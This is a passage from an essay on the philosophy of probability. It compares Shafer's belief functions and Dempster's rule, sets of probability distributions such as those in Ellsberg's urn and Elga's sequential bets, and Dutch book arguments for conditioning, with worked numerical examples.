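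She can also assume less about Curt. Suppose her evidence gives her reason to think he will keep his pace but no positive reason to think he will slow down or collapse. She then puts 0.85 on his keeping it and leaves the other 0.15 on the whole frame, whereas a Bayesian would have to give that 0.15 to his failing to keep it. With the same numbers for Cowan, her degree of belief that Curt will win is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and her degree of belief that Cowan will win is 0.

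### The fossils and the house

No evidence in the race analysis conflicts, so there was nothing to discard. That isn't true of the fossils from Lake Turkana. Shafer and Tversky number the five hypotheses about them from B1, a single species, to B5, three species. Under B2, the robust fossils are males and the slender ones females of one species, and *Homo erectus* is a second species. B3 and B4 are the other two-species hypotheses.

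| Argument | Masses |
|---|---|
| Two species could not coexist once one had culture | 0.75 on B1, 0.25 on the whole frame |
| The forms differ too much | 0.50 on B5, 0.45 on "B2 or B5", 0.04 on a wider set, 0.01 on the whole frame |
| Two of the forms are missing from the Far East | 0.99 on "B2 or B5", 0.01 on the whole frame |

In print, the wider set in the second row is "B2 or B3 or B4". This must be a slip, because the combined masses in the article follow only if the set contains B5. (The two main results below come out the same either way.)

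The support for a single species remains only if the other two arguments are both worthless, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01. Almost all of the 0.75 therefore falls on contradictions, and we discard it. Dividing the rest by its total gives degrees of belief of 0.4998 in three species, 0.9992 in "B2 or B5" and 0.0003 in a single species. The argument about culture hardly matters, since without it the first two figures would have been 0.5 and 0.9995.

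The Bayesian analysis also gave 0.9992 to "B2 or B5", but it gave 0.80 to three species. The difference comes from the 0.25 that the argument about culture left over. The Bayesian had to divide it among four hypotheses and gave B5 twice as much as B2, whereas the belief-function analysis leaves it undivided. Shafer and Tversky consider the belief-function argument stronger because it assumes slightly less. Its conclusion is also less specific, since about half the mass rests on "B2 or B5" without favoring either.

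*Two Theories of Probability* uses Shafer's example of a Kansas house to show how weak items of evidence can reinforce one another. Three lines of reasoning lead to the conclusion that the section with the concrete floor was built first.

- The stubs in the attic support it directly, to degree 0.80.
- The neighbour's story supports it to degree 0.08. Shafer gave 0.2 to the neighbour's memory that the house had been a quarry office and 0.4 to the inference that such an office would have had a concrete floor.
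- His impression that the partition rests on the concrete floor, worth 0.98, supports the conclusion if the partition was once the outside wall (0.80) or if the footing under the oak floor could never have held one (0.50). At least one of these two items is sound with a chance of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so this route is worth 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882.

The conclusion goes without support only if all three routes fail, so its degree of belief is

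1 − 0.20 × 0.92 × 0.118 = 0.978.

The Bayesian figure was above 0.999, partly because of the stubs. Shafer had held back 0.2 in case they had some explanation he hadn't thought of. In the Bayesian analysis he found no way to turn "something I have not thought of" into a probability of any size, so he gave the stubs a factor of 100. A Bayesian could reply that if he really had this doubt, he should have chosen a smaller factor.

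### What the numbers mean for a bettor

In his review of Shafer's first book, Williams also wanted belief functions to have a behavioural meaning, as Bayesian probabilities do through betting. Shafer offered only a loose connection to betting. Someone who buys tickets on what witnesses like Betty say, at 0.90 each, will at least break even in the long run, because he collects whenever the witness is reliable and sometimes when she isn't.

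In 1981 Shafer knew of no betting scheme that would single out belief functions. Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) supply one in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*. They take a person's degree of belief in A to be the highest price at which she would buy a ticket on A, with no obligation to sell at that price. They then add a condition about the least each ticket could pay, given what she is certain of. If these minimum payouts add up to at least as much for one collection of tickets as for another, whatever she might be certain of, then her separate prices for the tickets in the first collection must add up to at least as much as those for the second. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that, given some basic rules for accepting bets, prices that meet this condition are always belief functions, and that every belief function can arise this way.

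The spectator's prices pass this test. If she isn't certain of anything about the result, neither a ticket on Curt nor a ticket against him guarantees her any payment, although the two together guarantee 1. So she may offer less than 1 in total when she prices them separately.

The condition is harder to see as a requirement of rationality. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, considers independent tosses of two coins, each known to have a chance of heads of at least 1/2. The minimum chances, or lower probabilities, are 1/2 that the first coin lands heads, 1/2 that both coins land the same way, and 1/4 that both land heads. The lower probability that the first lands heads or both land the same way is only 1/2, since the first coin may be fair and the second may always land heads. But a belief function that assigns the first three values must give this last proposition at least 1/2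 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. Someone who knows only these facts about the coins would do better to use the lower probabilities as her prices, even though they break Kerkvliet and Meester's condition.

The betting interpretation therefore meets Williams's demand without making belief functions compulsory, which is enough for the constructive view. It does not support Dempster's rule, however, because Kerkvliet and Meester develop the theory without that rule.

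Degrees of belief can be linked to behaviour through surprise as well as through betting. Hsia (2013), in *Belief and Surprise*, equates a person's degree of belief in a proposition with how surprised she would be to learn that it was false. Someone who knows nothing about a restaurant would not be surprised to hear that it will hire a new waiter next month, or that it won't, so her degree of belief in each is 0.

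### Two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, usually told as a story about two doctors. One gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The rule multiplies the probabilities for each pair of diagnoses and discards the pairs that contradict each other. Only the pair where both doctors say "tumour" remains, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule then divides this by the total remaining, which is also 0.0001, and so treats the tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

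Black notes that other theories also have trouble with conflicting evidence. Here, a Bayesian gets the same answer if she starts with equal probabilities for the three illnesses and uses the doctors' numbers as likelihoods. The first doctor has ruled out concussion absolutely and the second has ruled out meningitis absolutely, so only the tumour is left for anyone who trusts both completely.

The remedy is to trust the doctors less, using a rule in Shafer's theory called discounting, which moves part of the mass to the whole frame. If each doctor has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, meningitis and concussion each get a degree of belief of 0.47, the tumour gets 0.01 and the remaining 0.05 stays uncommitted. This result is sensible, but somebody has to think of discounting, and the combined belief function doesn't show how much mass was discarded to reach it. Anyone who uses the combination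 rule should report that figure too, which is 0.9999 for the doctors before discounting and about 0.75 for the fossils.

### When is evidence independent?

If two experimenters each judge that a coin has a 0.25 probability of landing heads, Dempster's rule combines their judgments into a probability of heads of 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.5625), or 0.1. Black points out that this may be reasonable if the experimenters have independent evidence against heads, but not if both rely on much the same evidence. He complains that the theory does not clearly define what independence requires.

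Shafer's criterion for combining items of evidence by Dempster's rule is that they should interact only through the possibilities in the frame. He admitted that applying it takes judgment. Another person might suspect that Shafer's views about the footing and the attic stubs came from the same misunderstanding about how people build houses. If so, both views could be wrong together, and he should not have combined them by the rule.

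Bayesians also have to judge independence when they build an analysis, as Shafer told Seidenfeld. When two items of evidence turn out to be dependent, a user of belief functions must enlarge the frame or assess the two items together. A Bayesian can also ask how probable the second item is given both the hypothesis and the first. Shafer concedes in *Two Theories of Probability* that this extra option may make the Bayesian method more powerful, but he had seen no example in which it was both needed and usable.

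### Two situations, one belief function

Laskey questions the canonical example itself. In her second situation, the spy's first code is cruder, and "banana" in it can mean either that there will be no attack or that the spy couldn't find out. Nothing else changes, and we still learn nothing definite about the attack from the first code, so our degree of belief in "no attack" is still 2/3.

A Bayesian treats the two situations differently. Suppose the odds before the message arrived were a to 1 that the spy had seen there would be no attack, rather than failed to find out. The word "banana" changes these odds to 2a to 1 in the first situation and 3a to 1 in the second, where a spy who had seen there would be no attack would send "banana" in either code. The two situations therefore differ whatever the value of a. Laskey thinks that anyone who finds this compelling should reject the belief-function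 analysis of the theory's own standard example.

The first situation is awkward too. Williams had shown that if each code can turn only one message into the word received, the masses agree with a Bayesian analysis in which all the possible messages were equally probable beforehand. But if such spies fail ten times as often as they learn that there will be no attack, the probability that this spy learned it is only 1/6, even though the mass on "no attack" is 2/3.

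Shafer's example excludes this information by stipulating that we have no other evidence about the possible messages. In a note to his 1981 article, he allowed that someone might refuse to keep the original chances of the codes after seeing the message, and might use a statistical model in which the true message is the unknown quantity. He doubted that such a model would be useful without other evidence about the message. That is a fair defence in the first situation. But in the second, we know that a spy who had good news would have sent this word in either code, and the belief function cannot take this relevant fact into account.

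### Support and truth

Judea Pearl described a degree of belief in this theory as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* calls this idea a constant source of insight. But he thought that people should care more about the probability that the proposition is true. Shafer replied that sometimes nobody can construct that probability convincingly, which is why people turn to belief functions. He was also wary of Pearl's description because it suggests that witnesses like Betty would prove 90% of the time that a tree had fallen on his car, even though most of them would be talking about something else.

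Pearl also proposed a "sandwich principle", under which a person's belief in A should lie between what it would be if she learned B and what it would be if she learned that B was false. Belief functions can violate it. Suppose somebody writes "heads" or "tails" on a card, and a fair coin then lands out of sight. We have no evidence about which word is on the card. We assign a mass of 0.5 to the coin having landed heads and 0.5 to it having landed tails. Neither outcome implies that the coin matches the card, so our degree of belief in a match is 0. When we turn the card over, our belief in a match rises to 0.5, whichever word we find.

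Shafer accepted that this kind of result looks odd when a person knows that she is about to learn either B or its negation. He thought the principle was less compelling when she might learn many other things, and he pointed out that sets of probability distributions can violate it too. In the card example, the answer depends on whether the writer could have known how the coin would land. If she might have known, a degree of belief of 0 is reasonable, and seeing the word shouldn't raise it to 0.5. If she could not have known, the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever she wrote, and a good analysis would start from that chance. A careful user can therefore avoid the mistake, but only if she sees the right answer before applying the rules.

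### Can probability do it better?

Betty's report is a simple test of Lindley's 1987 challenge to do anything that probability could not do better. A Bayesian needs two more numbers, which are how often trees fall on cars and how often an unreliable witness would report that one had. Suppose a tree falls on a car 1 time in 100. If unreliable witnesses report a fallen tree 1 time in 100, whether or not one fell, the probability that a tree fell is 0.90, the same as Shafer's figure. If they report one half the time, the probability is 0.16.

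This favours Lindley, because the Bayesian analysis draws attention to something important that Shafer's leaves out. Shafer could add the rarity of falling trees as further evidence. Dempster's rule would then reduce his degree of belief to 0.09, which is the answer a Bayesian gets by assuming that unreliable witnesses always report a fallen tree. But the Bayesian's advantage depends on having some idea of what unreliable witnesses say. Without that, she can get any answer from 0.09 to 1, and an exact probability would hide how little she knows.

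Probability can always represent the problem, as Lindley said, but whether it does so better than belief functions depends on whether anyone can supply the extra numbers it needs. Belief functions have a modest advantage by that test in the swimming race and fossil examples, but the spy and two-coin examples count against them. Four examples are too few to show that either method is generally better.

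Even if Lindley was right that a Bayesian analysis would turn out better on every real problem, the Bayesian norm wouldn't follow, because the gaps in the arguments from betting, preference, accuracy and consistency don't depend on the success of belief functions. The spectator could also defend her 0.8 and 0.05 in another non-additive language, that of lower probabilities. Some philosophers prefer belief functions to lower probabilities. Smith (2022), for example, uses belief functions in *Respecting evidence* to model degrees of belief that are meant to respect the available evidence.

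However, the constructive view would lose its most developed example and much of its practical interest. If the Bayesian language always did best, its record would give people a good reason to use it for everything, even though rationality would not require it.

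## Whether a rational person needs one exact probability

Many philosophers, statisticians and economists would accept the spectator's 0.80 and 0.05 as lower probabilities. They think a rational person must have coherent judgments but need not have one exact probability for every proposition, and sometimes should not have one. This middle position gives up the Bayesian claim of exactness and keeps modified versions of the other Bayesian claims.

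### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, sets out a choice between bets I and II and another between bets III and IV.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
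| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I and IV. They know that their chances of winning with these are 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the chances for II and III depend on the unknown proportion. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself chose this way in 1958.

No single probability distribution fits these choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers I to II must have P(red) > P(black). If she also prefers IV to III, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. A Bayesian could try to explain the Allais choices by redescribing the prizes, but that is harder here because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

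The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls these preferences a robust but by no means universal finding, and notes that some experiments found them less common than people usually suppose.

### Working with a set of distributions

A person can keep every distribution that fits what she knows about the urn instead of picking one. Each distribution gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. As before, a proposition's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that the distributions in the set give it.

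| | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The upper probability of a proposition is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. The lower probabilities of black and not-black sum to only 1/3, although each distribution in the set is additive.

When she learns something, she conditions each distribution on it separately. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red becomes 1/3 under the distribution in which all 60 unknown balls are black, and 1 under the one in which they are all yellow. Her new range for red is 1/3 to 1.

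She also needs a rule for choosing. One cautious rule is to compare the bets by their lowest expected payoff under any of the distributions. These payoffs are $33 for bet I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV, so the rule selects I over II and IV over III. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a generalisation of this rule to computer programs that learn from rewards, and finds that they do better in the worst case than classical ones. This supports the rule for anyone who wants to limit the worst case, but it doesn't show that a rational person must want that.

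The set can come from everyday judgments instead of an urn. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) builds one from a football fan's judgments that her team probably won't win, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgments give a win a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3.

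These ranges contain less information than the set. For example, they allow 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, although she judged a win at least as probable as a draw. A Bayesian who wanted a single distribution might choose the most even one, with 1/3 for each result. Walley objects that she would have got the same distribution if she had known nothing about the game.

### What the set represents

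People who use the same mathematics disagree about what the set of distributions represents. I. J. Good pictured a distribution inside a black box, which suggests that the person has one distribution and the set lists the candidates for it. A strict Bayesian can accept this, because nobody can measure a degree of belief perfectly. Levi calls this state "imprecise" and contrasts it with an "indeterminate" one, in which the person is committed to no single distribution and may use any of several to calculate expected utilities.

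In Ellsberg's urn problem, a person with one hidden distribution could not prefer both I to II and IV to III. On Levi's account, she may choose an option if at least one of her permissible distributions ranks it best. Each of the four bets passes this test within its pair, so she can use a second rule, such as avoiding the worst case, to choose I and IV. Levi says that she has not broken the sure-thing principle, since she doesn't categorically prefer I to II or IV to III.

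He adds that she would face a different problem if she had to make both choices at once. Bets I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, as do bets II and III, so caution gives her no reason to favour either pair.

Levi's account leaves some decisions open, and the same difficulty arises in forecasting. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that a forecaster with one distribution can rank her possible reports by expected score and submit the best. A forecaster with a set of distributions may be unable to rank them, and so may not know what to report.

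Walley starts from prices, much as C. A. B. Smith did with one-sided bets. An event's lower probability is the price below which a person will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and its upper probability is the price above which she will sell one. At prices between the two, she may reasonably buy or sell. Bayesians assume that the two limits must be equal, which Walley calls the "dogma of precision". *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) gives the example of a ticket that pays if a die lands on six, where the die comes from a varied collection and nobody knows which one it is. The buying limit should be the lowest chance of a six among the dice in the collection, and the selling limit should be the highest.

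Walley derives his theory from three requirements on a person's highest buying prices, with the stakes in units of utility:

- She will pay up to the smallest amount that a gamble can return.
- If the stakes are multiplied by some positive number, so is her price.
- Her price for two gambles together is at least the sum of her prices for each.

The third requirement allows the spectator to value her two tickets more as a pair than separately. As in Smith's scheme, prices that meet the requirements correspond to a set of additive distributions, but Walley denies that one of those distributions must be the true one.

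On Shafer's constructive reading, the set of distributions belongs to the standard example, such as a bag whose contents are only partly known. A spectator who compares her evidence with that bag isn't claiming to have a set of distributions in her head. Walley partly agrees, and credits the theory of belief functions with not treating a degree of belief as a bound on some unknown probability, even though a set of distributions can reproduce that degree of belief mathematically.

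A range has exact ends, which may seem no easier to justify than an exact probability. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, observes that someone who says a probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8 would say with more confidence that it lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and with less that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75. He proposes attaching a confidence weight to each bound. Walley's simpler answer is that the bounds need not be the tightest possible, just as we can truthfully say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing his dates. This answer works if the bounds only report part of what a person thinks, but their exact values still matter when she uses them with the cautious rule to make a decision.

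### When nothing justifies a number

Savage's proof gets exact numbers by assuming that a person can compare any event with long sequences of coin tosses. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, considers a patient deciding whether to have major surgery. He doubts that thinking about coin tosses would help her, and he sees nothing irrational in leaving them out. He proposes that a requirement of pure rationality should still hold when we remove some possibilities from a problem. Savage's assumption fails this test because it requires very improbable events, and removing the coin tosses may leave none that are improbable enough.

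In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue more directly against requiring an exact probability. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and a listener who doesn't know whether these words name enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical objects. If she satisfies Savage's postulates, she assigns an exact probability, such as 72.3%, to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. She has no reason to choose this number over any other, though choosing it involves no inconsistency. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

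They distinguish the internal coherence of a person's beliefs from their coherence with data and scientific reasoning. Someone who assigns probability zero to smoking being harmful can satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and conditioning on evidence will never change her mind. Rationality therefore requires more than the postulates. If it also requires a person to hold only beliefs that she can justify, this requirement conflicts with the postulates' demand for a single distribution whenever her evidence doesn't justify one.

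Suppose a health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and she knows neither probability. She could rely on established practice wherever she can't justify a preference, which means giving up the requirement to rank every pair of acts. Or she could compare the worst cases, which can violate the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither course is perfectly rational, but they think the same is true of inventing a probability and acting as if she knew it.

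A Bayesian can argue that a person without an exact probability still has to act, and that whatever she does will be the best choice for some probability. This is true of a single decision between two options, but it doesn't give her a reason to adopt that probability or to use it in her next decision.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr (2019) has a better reply for the Bayesian. She defends exact degrees of belief by arguing that, combined with uncertainty about which degrees of belief one ought to have, they can replace a set of probabilities. The official could then have a probability of 0.4 and still doubt that her evidence supported 0.4. This lets a Bayesian represent her doubt, but it doesn't explain why she should act on 0.4.

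Gilboa and colleagues find the sure-thing principle less compelling in some problems than in others. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 balls that are black or red in an unknown proportion. If someone prefers to bet on the first urn whichever colour she bets on, no single probability distribution fits her preferences. Black and red in the second urn would both need a probability below 1/2, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

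But a critic can show that she breaks the sure-thing principle only by inventing states that specify a draw from each urn, although she will see only one draw. He must then ask her to suppose different prizes when the two draws differ in colour, though she will never know whether they did. She is offered only four bets, but the critic's table contains sixteen possible acts. With the three-colour urn, by contrast, she can check whether the ball was yellow.

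### Avoiding ambiguity

Economists call a prospect ambiguous if its probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts the urn choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as letting irrelevant past costs affect decisions or avoiding information.

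The published version, *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), attributes the choices to a misplaced habit. People learn to be wary of bets because whoever offers one may be able to manipulate the odds, and they stay wary in experiments where nobody can. This may well explain many of the choices. The spectator had a similar reason for refusing to sell a stranger a ticket against Curt. But such wariness can't be the whole case for using sets of distributions, because the health official has no opponent and still lacks a probability.

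In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that existing theories had not shown the urn choices to be rational. He proposes that a person facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity itself. He accepts that robust choices depend on context and can break the usual consistency rules, and considers this legitimate.

### When learning widens the range

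The charge about avoiding information rests on a real feature of sets of distributions, which philosophers call dilation. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post, reports an argument by the philosopher Roger White that uses a fair coin with a proposition on one side and its negation on the other. We can use Shafer's question of whether there is life around Sirius. Someone who knows the answer has covered one face of the coin with the label "life" and the other with "no life", putting the true label on heads. A person with no evidence about Sirius lets her probability for life range from 0 to 1. Her probability for heads is exactly 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair.

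The coin lands with "life" showing. Take any distribution in her set, and let x be the probability it gives to life. This label shows if there is life and the coin lands heads, or if there is no life and it lands tails, so its probability was x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. The new probability of heads is therefore

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, her range for heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to the whole scale. If she had seen the other label, the new probability would have been 1 − x, which has the same range, so she knew before the toss that this would happen either way. Her lower probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 0 in both cases, which also violates Pearl's sandwich principle.

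White concludes that she should have given life a probability of 1/2 from the start. Joyce, who defends the use of sets, replies that the two labels leave her in different states of belief even though the ranges are the same. A distribution that gives life a probability of 0.8 gives heads 0.8 after one label and 0.2 after the other. These average to the original 1/2, a connection that the range alone doesn't show. She has also learned that the coin landed heads if and only if there is life around Sirius, so her ignorance about Sirius now affects what she can say about the coin.

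Joyce's reply removes the apparent contradiction, but the practical problem remains for anyone who uses the cautious rule. Suppose such a person can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks at the label, the ticket's expected value is $50 under every distribution, so she expects to gain $10. After she looks, the lowest expected result of buying is a loss of $40, so she will refuse. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to $10 not to look. Good proved that a Bayesian who plans to condition never has a reason to pay to avoid free evidence.

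Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that such results come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. That is a reasonable defence of the person with the ticket, who can't stay cautious, look at the label and still be sure of carrying out her original plan to buy. But the Bayesian still has an advantage in this kind of case.

### Two bets in a row

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting without them. He applies this even to his opening example, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it seems wrong to have any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

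Elga considers two bets on a proposition H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person who cares only about money knows that she will be offered A and then B, and that her opinion about H won't change in between. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or not H is true, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both.

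Someone with an exact probability for H always accepts at least one of the bets, because she accepts A if her probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. But suppose someone's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Her expected loss could then be as large as $5 on bet A and $7.50 on bet B, so rules like Levi's and Walley's permit her to refuse each of them.

The spectator has the same problem. Suppose the stranger offers to buy a ticket on Curt from her for 0.90, and then to sell her one for 0.85. Her range is 0.80 to 0.95, so she may refuse both offers and miss a certain profit of 0.05.

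Elga rejects several ways out:

- She could bet at the middle of her range. But then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as hard to justify as an exact probability of 0.45.
- Refusing A could narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she would accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain.
- She could plan, when she refuses A, to accept B. But someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently because of a bet she has already refused.
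- She could judge the two refusals irrational as a sequence, though each is permissible. Elga thinks this has the same fault as the plan.

Levi accepts the consequence that Elga finds absurd. He sees no obligation to use the same probability distribution for both decisions. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Elga's premise is persuasive when the person knows both offers in advance, since she can see that accepting both is better than refusing both, whatever happens.

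But it doesn't follow that she needs an exact probability. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the cautious rule avoids his objection if she looks ahead. If she accepts A, she will later accept B, because a certain $5 is better than a bet whose lowest expected result is −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B and get nothing, so she accepts both. The same reasoning leads the spectator to sell her ticket for 0.90 and buy one for 0.85. Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, as in the coin example.

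He also corrects his account of the midpoint rule. He had thought it would make people bet as if they had exact probabilities, but the philosopher Sarah Moss showed him that it may not. For example, the midpoints of the football fan's ranges are 5/12 for a win, 3/8 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. These sum to 23/24, so someone who sold tickets on all three outcomes at these prices would lose money whatever the result.

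In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss argues that our complicated intuitions about sequences of choices are evidence for sets of probabilities. Chandler shows that at least one theory of such sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and says Elga gave no reason to insist on the stronger one. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013), Sud also finds a rule that handles the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder to avoid.

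The dispute has practical consequences. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's conclusion to reject an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. That argument relies on sets of probabilities, because an action can have good expected results under some distributions in the set and bad ones under others. But Elga's correction means his argument no longer rules out such sets. The corrected argument shows that a person who uses them must choose her decision rule carefully and may have to accept some odd results.

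### A wider norm or none

Levi and Walley reject the demand for one exact number, but they still set a standard for rational judgment. Levi says that even superhuman reasoners should not always have exact probabilities, so he isn't just making an allowance for human weakness. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that demanding exact probabilities "imposes the wrong regulative ideal", because a person who meets the demand may fail to give her evidence its due. On this view, the spectator's 0.80 and 0.05 are acceptable, but assigning 0.60 to both a proposition and its negation is irrational on any subject.

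Shafer would not defend 0.60 and 0.60 either, because neither lower probabilities nor belief functions have a standard example that fits them. But he treats this as a rule of those languages, and he doesn't claim that everyone must use them. The difference matters in practice when a person has conflicting evidence, such as Betty's and Sally's reports about the fallen tree. Dempster's rule can combine both reports. If we instead read them as lower probabilities of 0.9 that a tree fell and 0.8 that none did, no additive distribution satisfies both, so a person who accepted both would be incoherent and would have to revise at least one.

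If the two women agree that a tree fell, every distribution that satisfies both lower probabilities gives that event a probability of at least 0.9. To raise this minimum to 0.98, the figure Dempster's rule gives, the person must add a judgment about how the reports are related.

Walley is nonetheless close to Shafer in practice. He thinks Bayesian probabilities, belief functions and the possibility measures of fuzzy logic are each useful for special kinds of problem, but he considers only his own theory general enough for the most common types of uncertainty. He also expects the rules of any theory to be justified by what its numbers mean for action.

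Gilboa and colleagues come closer still, because they call the search for one set of rules that defines rational choice everywhere "misguided". They compare rationality to morality, where a person may feel that she should give money to a beggar and also that she should treat all equally poor people alike, but can't do both. In their view, everyone has some reason to follow Savage's postulates, but the need to justify one's beliefs may outweigh it. Shafer doesn't accept that everyone has such a reason.

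## Whether new evidence must be taken in by conditioning

Someone who learns something has to revise her degrees of belief, whether she started with one exact distribution or a set of them. Bayesians say she must do so by conditioning. The betting argument gives her a reason, before she learns anything, to use the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) as her rate for bets on A that are called off if B is false. Bayesians also need to show that she should adopt the same number as her degree of belief in A after she learns B.

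### Two betting rates

Suppose for now that the spectator at the swim meet is a Bayesian with exact probabilities. She gives a probability of 0.50 that Curt's lead will have grown by the 1,200-yard mark, and 0.45 that it will have grown and he will go on to win. A stranger offers her one of de Finetti's called-off bets, a ticket on Curt that refunds her money if the lead doesn't grow. She can win the bet, lose it or have it called off, and Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti likewise let the statement "if the lead grows, Curt will win" be true, false or void. By the ratio formula, her rate for the bet should be 0.45/0.50, or 0.90.

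Now suppose she watches the lead grow, and the stranger asks for her rate on an ordinary ticket on Curt. De Finetti took it to be 0.90 again. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that this is a further, "dynamic" assumption, which the rules of probability don't contain. Her earlier rate depended on what she thought then about races in which the lead grows, and she may think differently once she has seen it happen. Ramsey had noticed this problem in 1926, when he warned that coming to know something might change a person's whole system of beliefs.

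In a game of chance, there is good reason for the two rates to agree. When the first die lands on six, one game in six ends in a double six, so a player who has seen that first six should give a double six a probability of 1/6. In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer accepts this reasoning for any news about the outcome of such a game, provided there is no trickery in how the player learns it.

### A Dutch book over time

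The philosopher David Lewis based an argument for the dynamic assumption on a theorem. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) reports that he proved it in a handout for a 1972 Princeton seminar, and that Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis.

Suppose the spectator plans to lower her rate for Curt to 0.80 if the lead grows, although her rate for the called-off bet is 0.90. A bookmaker who knows her plan can proceed as follows:

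1. Before the 1,200-yard mark, he sells her the called-off ticket on Curt for 0.90.
2. At the same time, he sells her a small ticket that pays 0.10 if the lead grows. Her probability for that is 0.50, so she pays 0.05.
3. If the lead grows, he buys the ticket on Curt back from her for 0.80.

If the lead doesn't grow, she gets her 0.90 back and loses 0.05 on the small ticket. If it does grow, she loses 0.10 by reselling the ticket on Curt and gains 0.05 on the small one, so she again loses 0.05 overall. If she had planned to raise her rate above 0.90, he would have taken the opposite side of each bet. If she plans to stay at 0.90, the later trade gives him nothing he couldn't have had at the start.

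*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) states Lewis's result for "certain natural learning scenarios", in which the spectator has a list of the things she may learn, will learn exactly one of them, and has a rule for responding to each. The bookmaker needs all three conditions. If she might also notice that Curt's stroke has become ragged, or that Cowan is waving to a friend, he can't tell what price she will ask when he comes to buy the ticket back. He must also know her rule in advance. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that a person who simply settles on new degrees of belief after learning B is not open to a Dutch book, however she arrives at them, so the spectator could escape by having no rule. The argument shows that if she commits herself to a rule for a known list of things she may learn, the rule should be conditioning, but it gives her no reason to commit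 herself.

Some philosophers think the argument proves too much, because the same kind of bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates the Reflection Principle, which says that if a person knows she will believe something tomorrow, she should believe it today. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) considers someone who may become sure, after ten drinks, that she can drive safely. While sober, she might pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if she can't, and after the drinks she might pay 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if she can. If she buys both, she loses 0.59 whether or not she can drive safely. But it would be absurd for her to avoid the loss by deciding now that she can drive safely after ten drinks.

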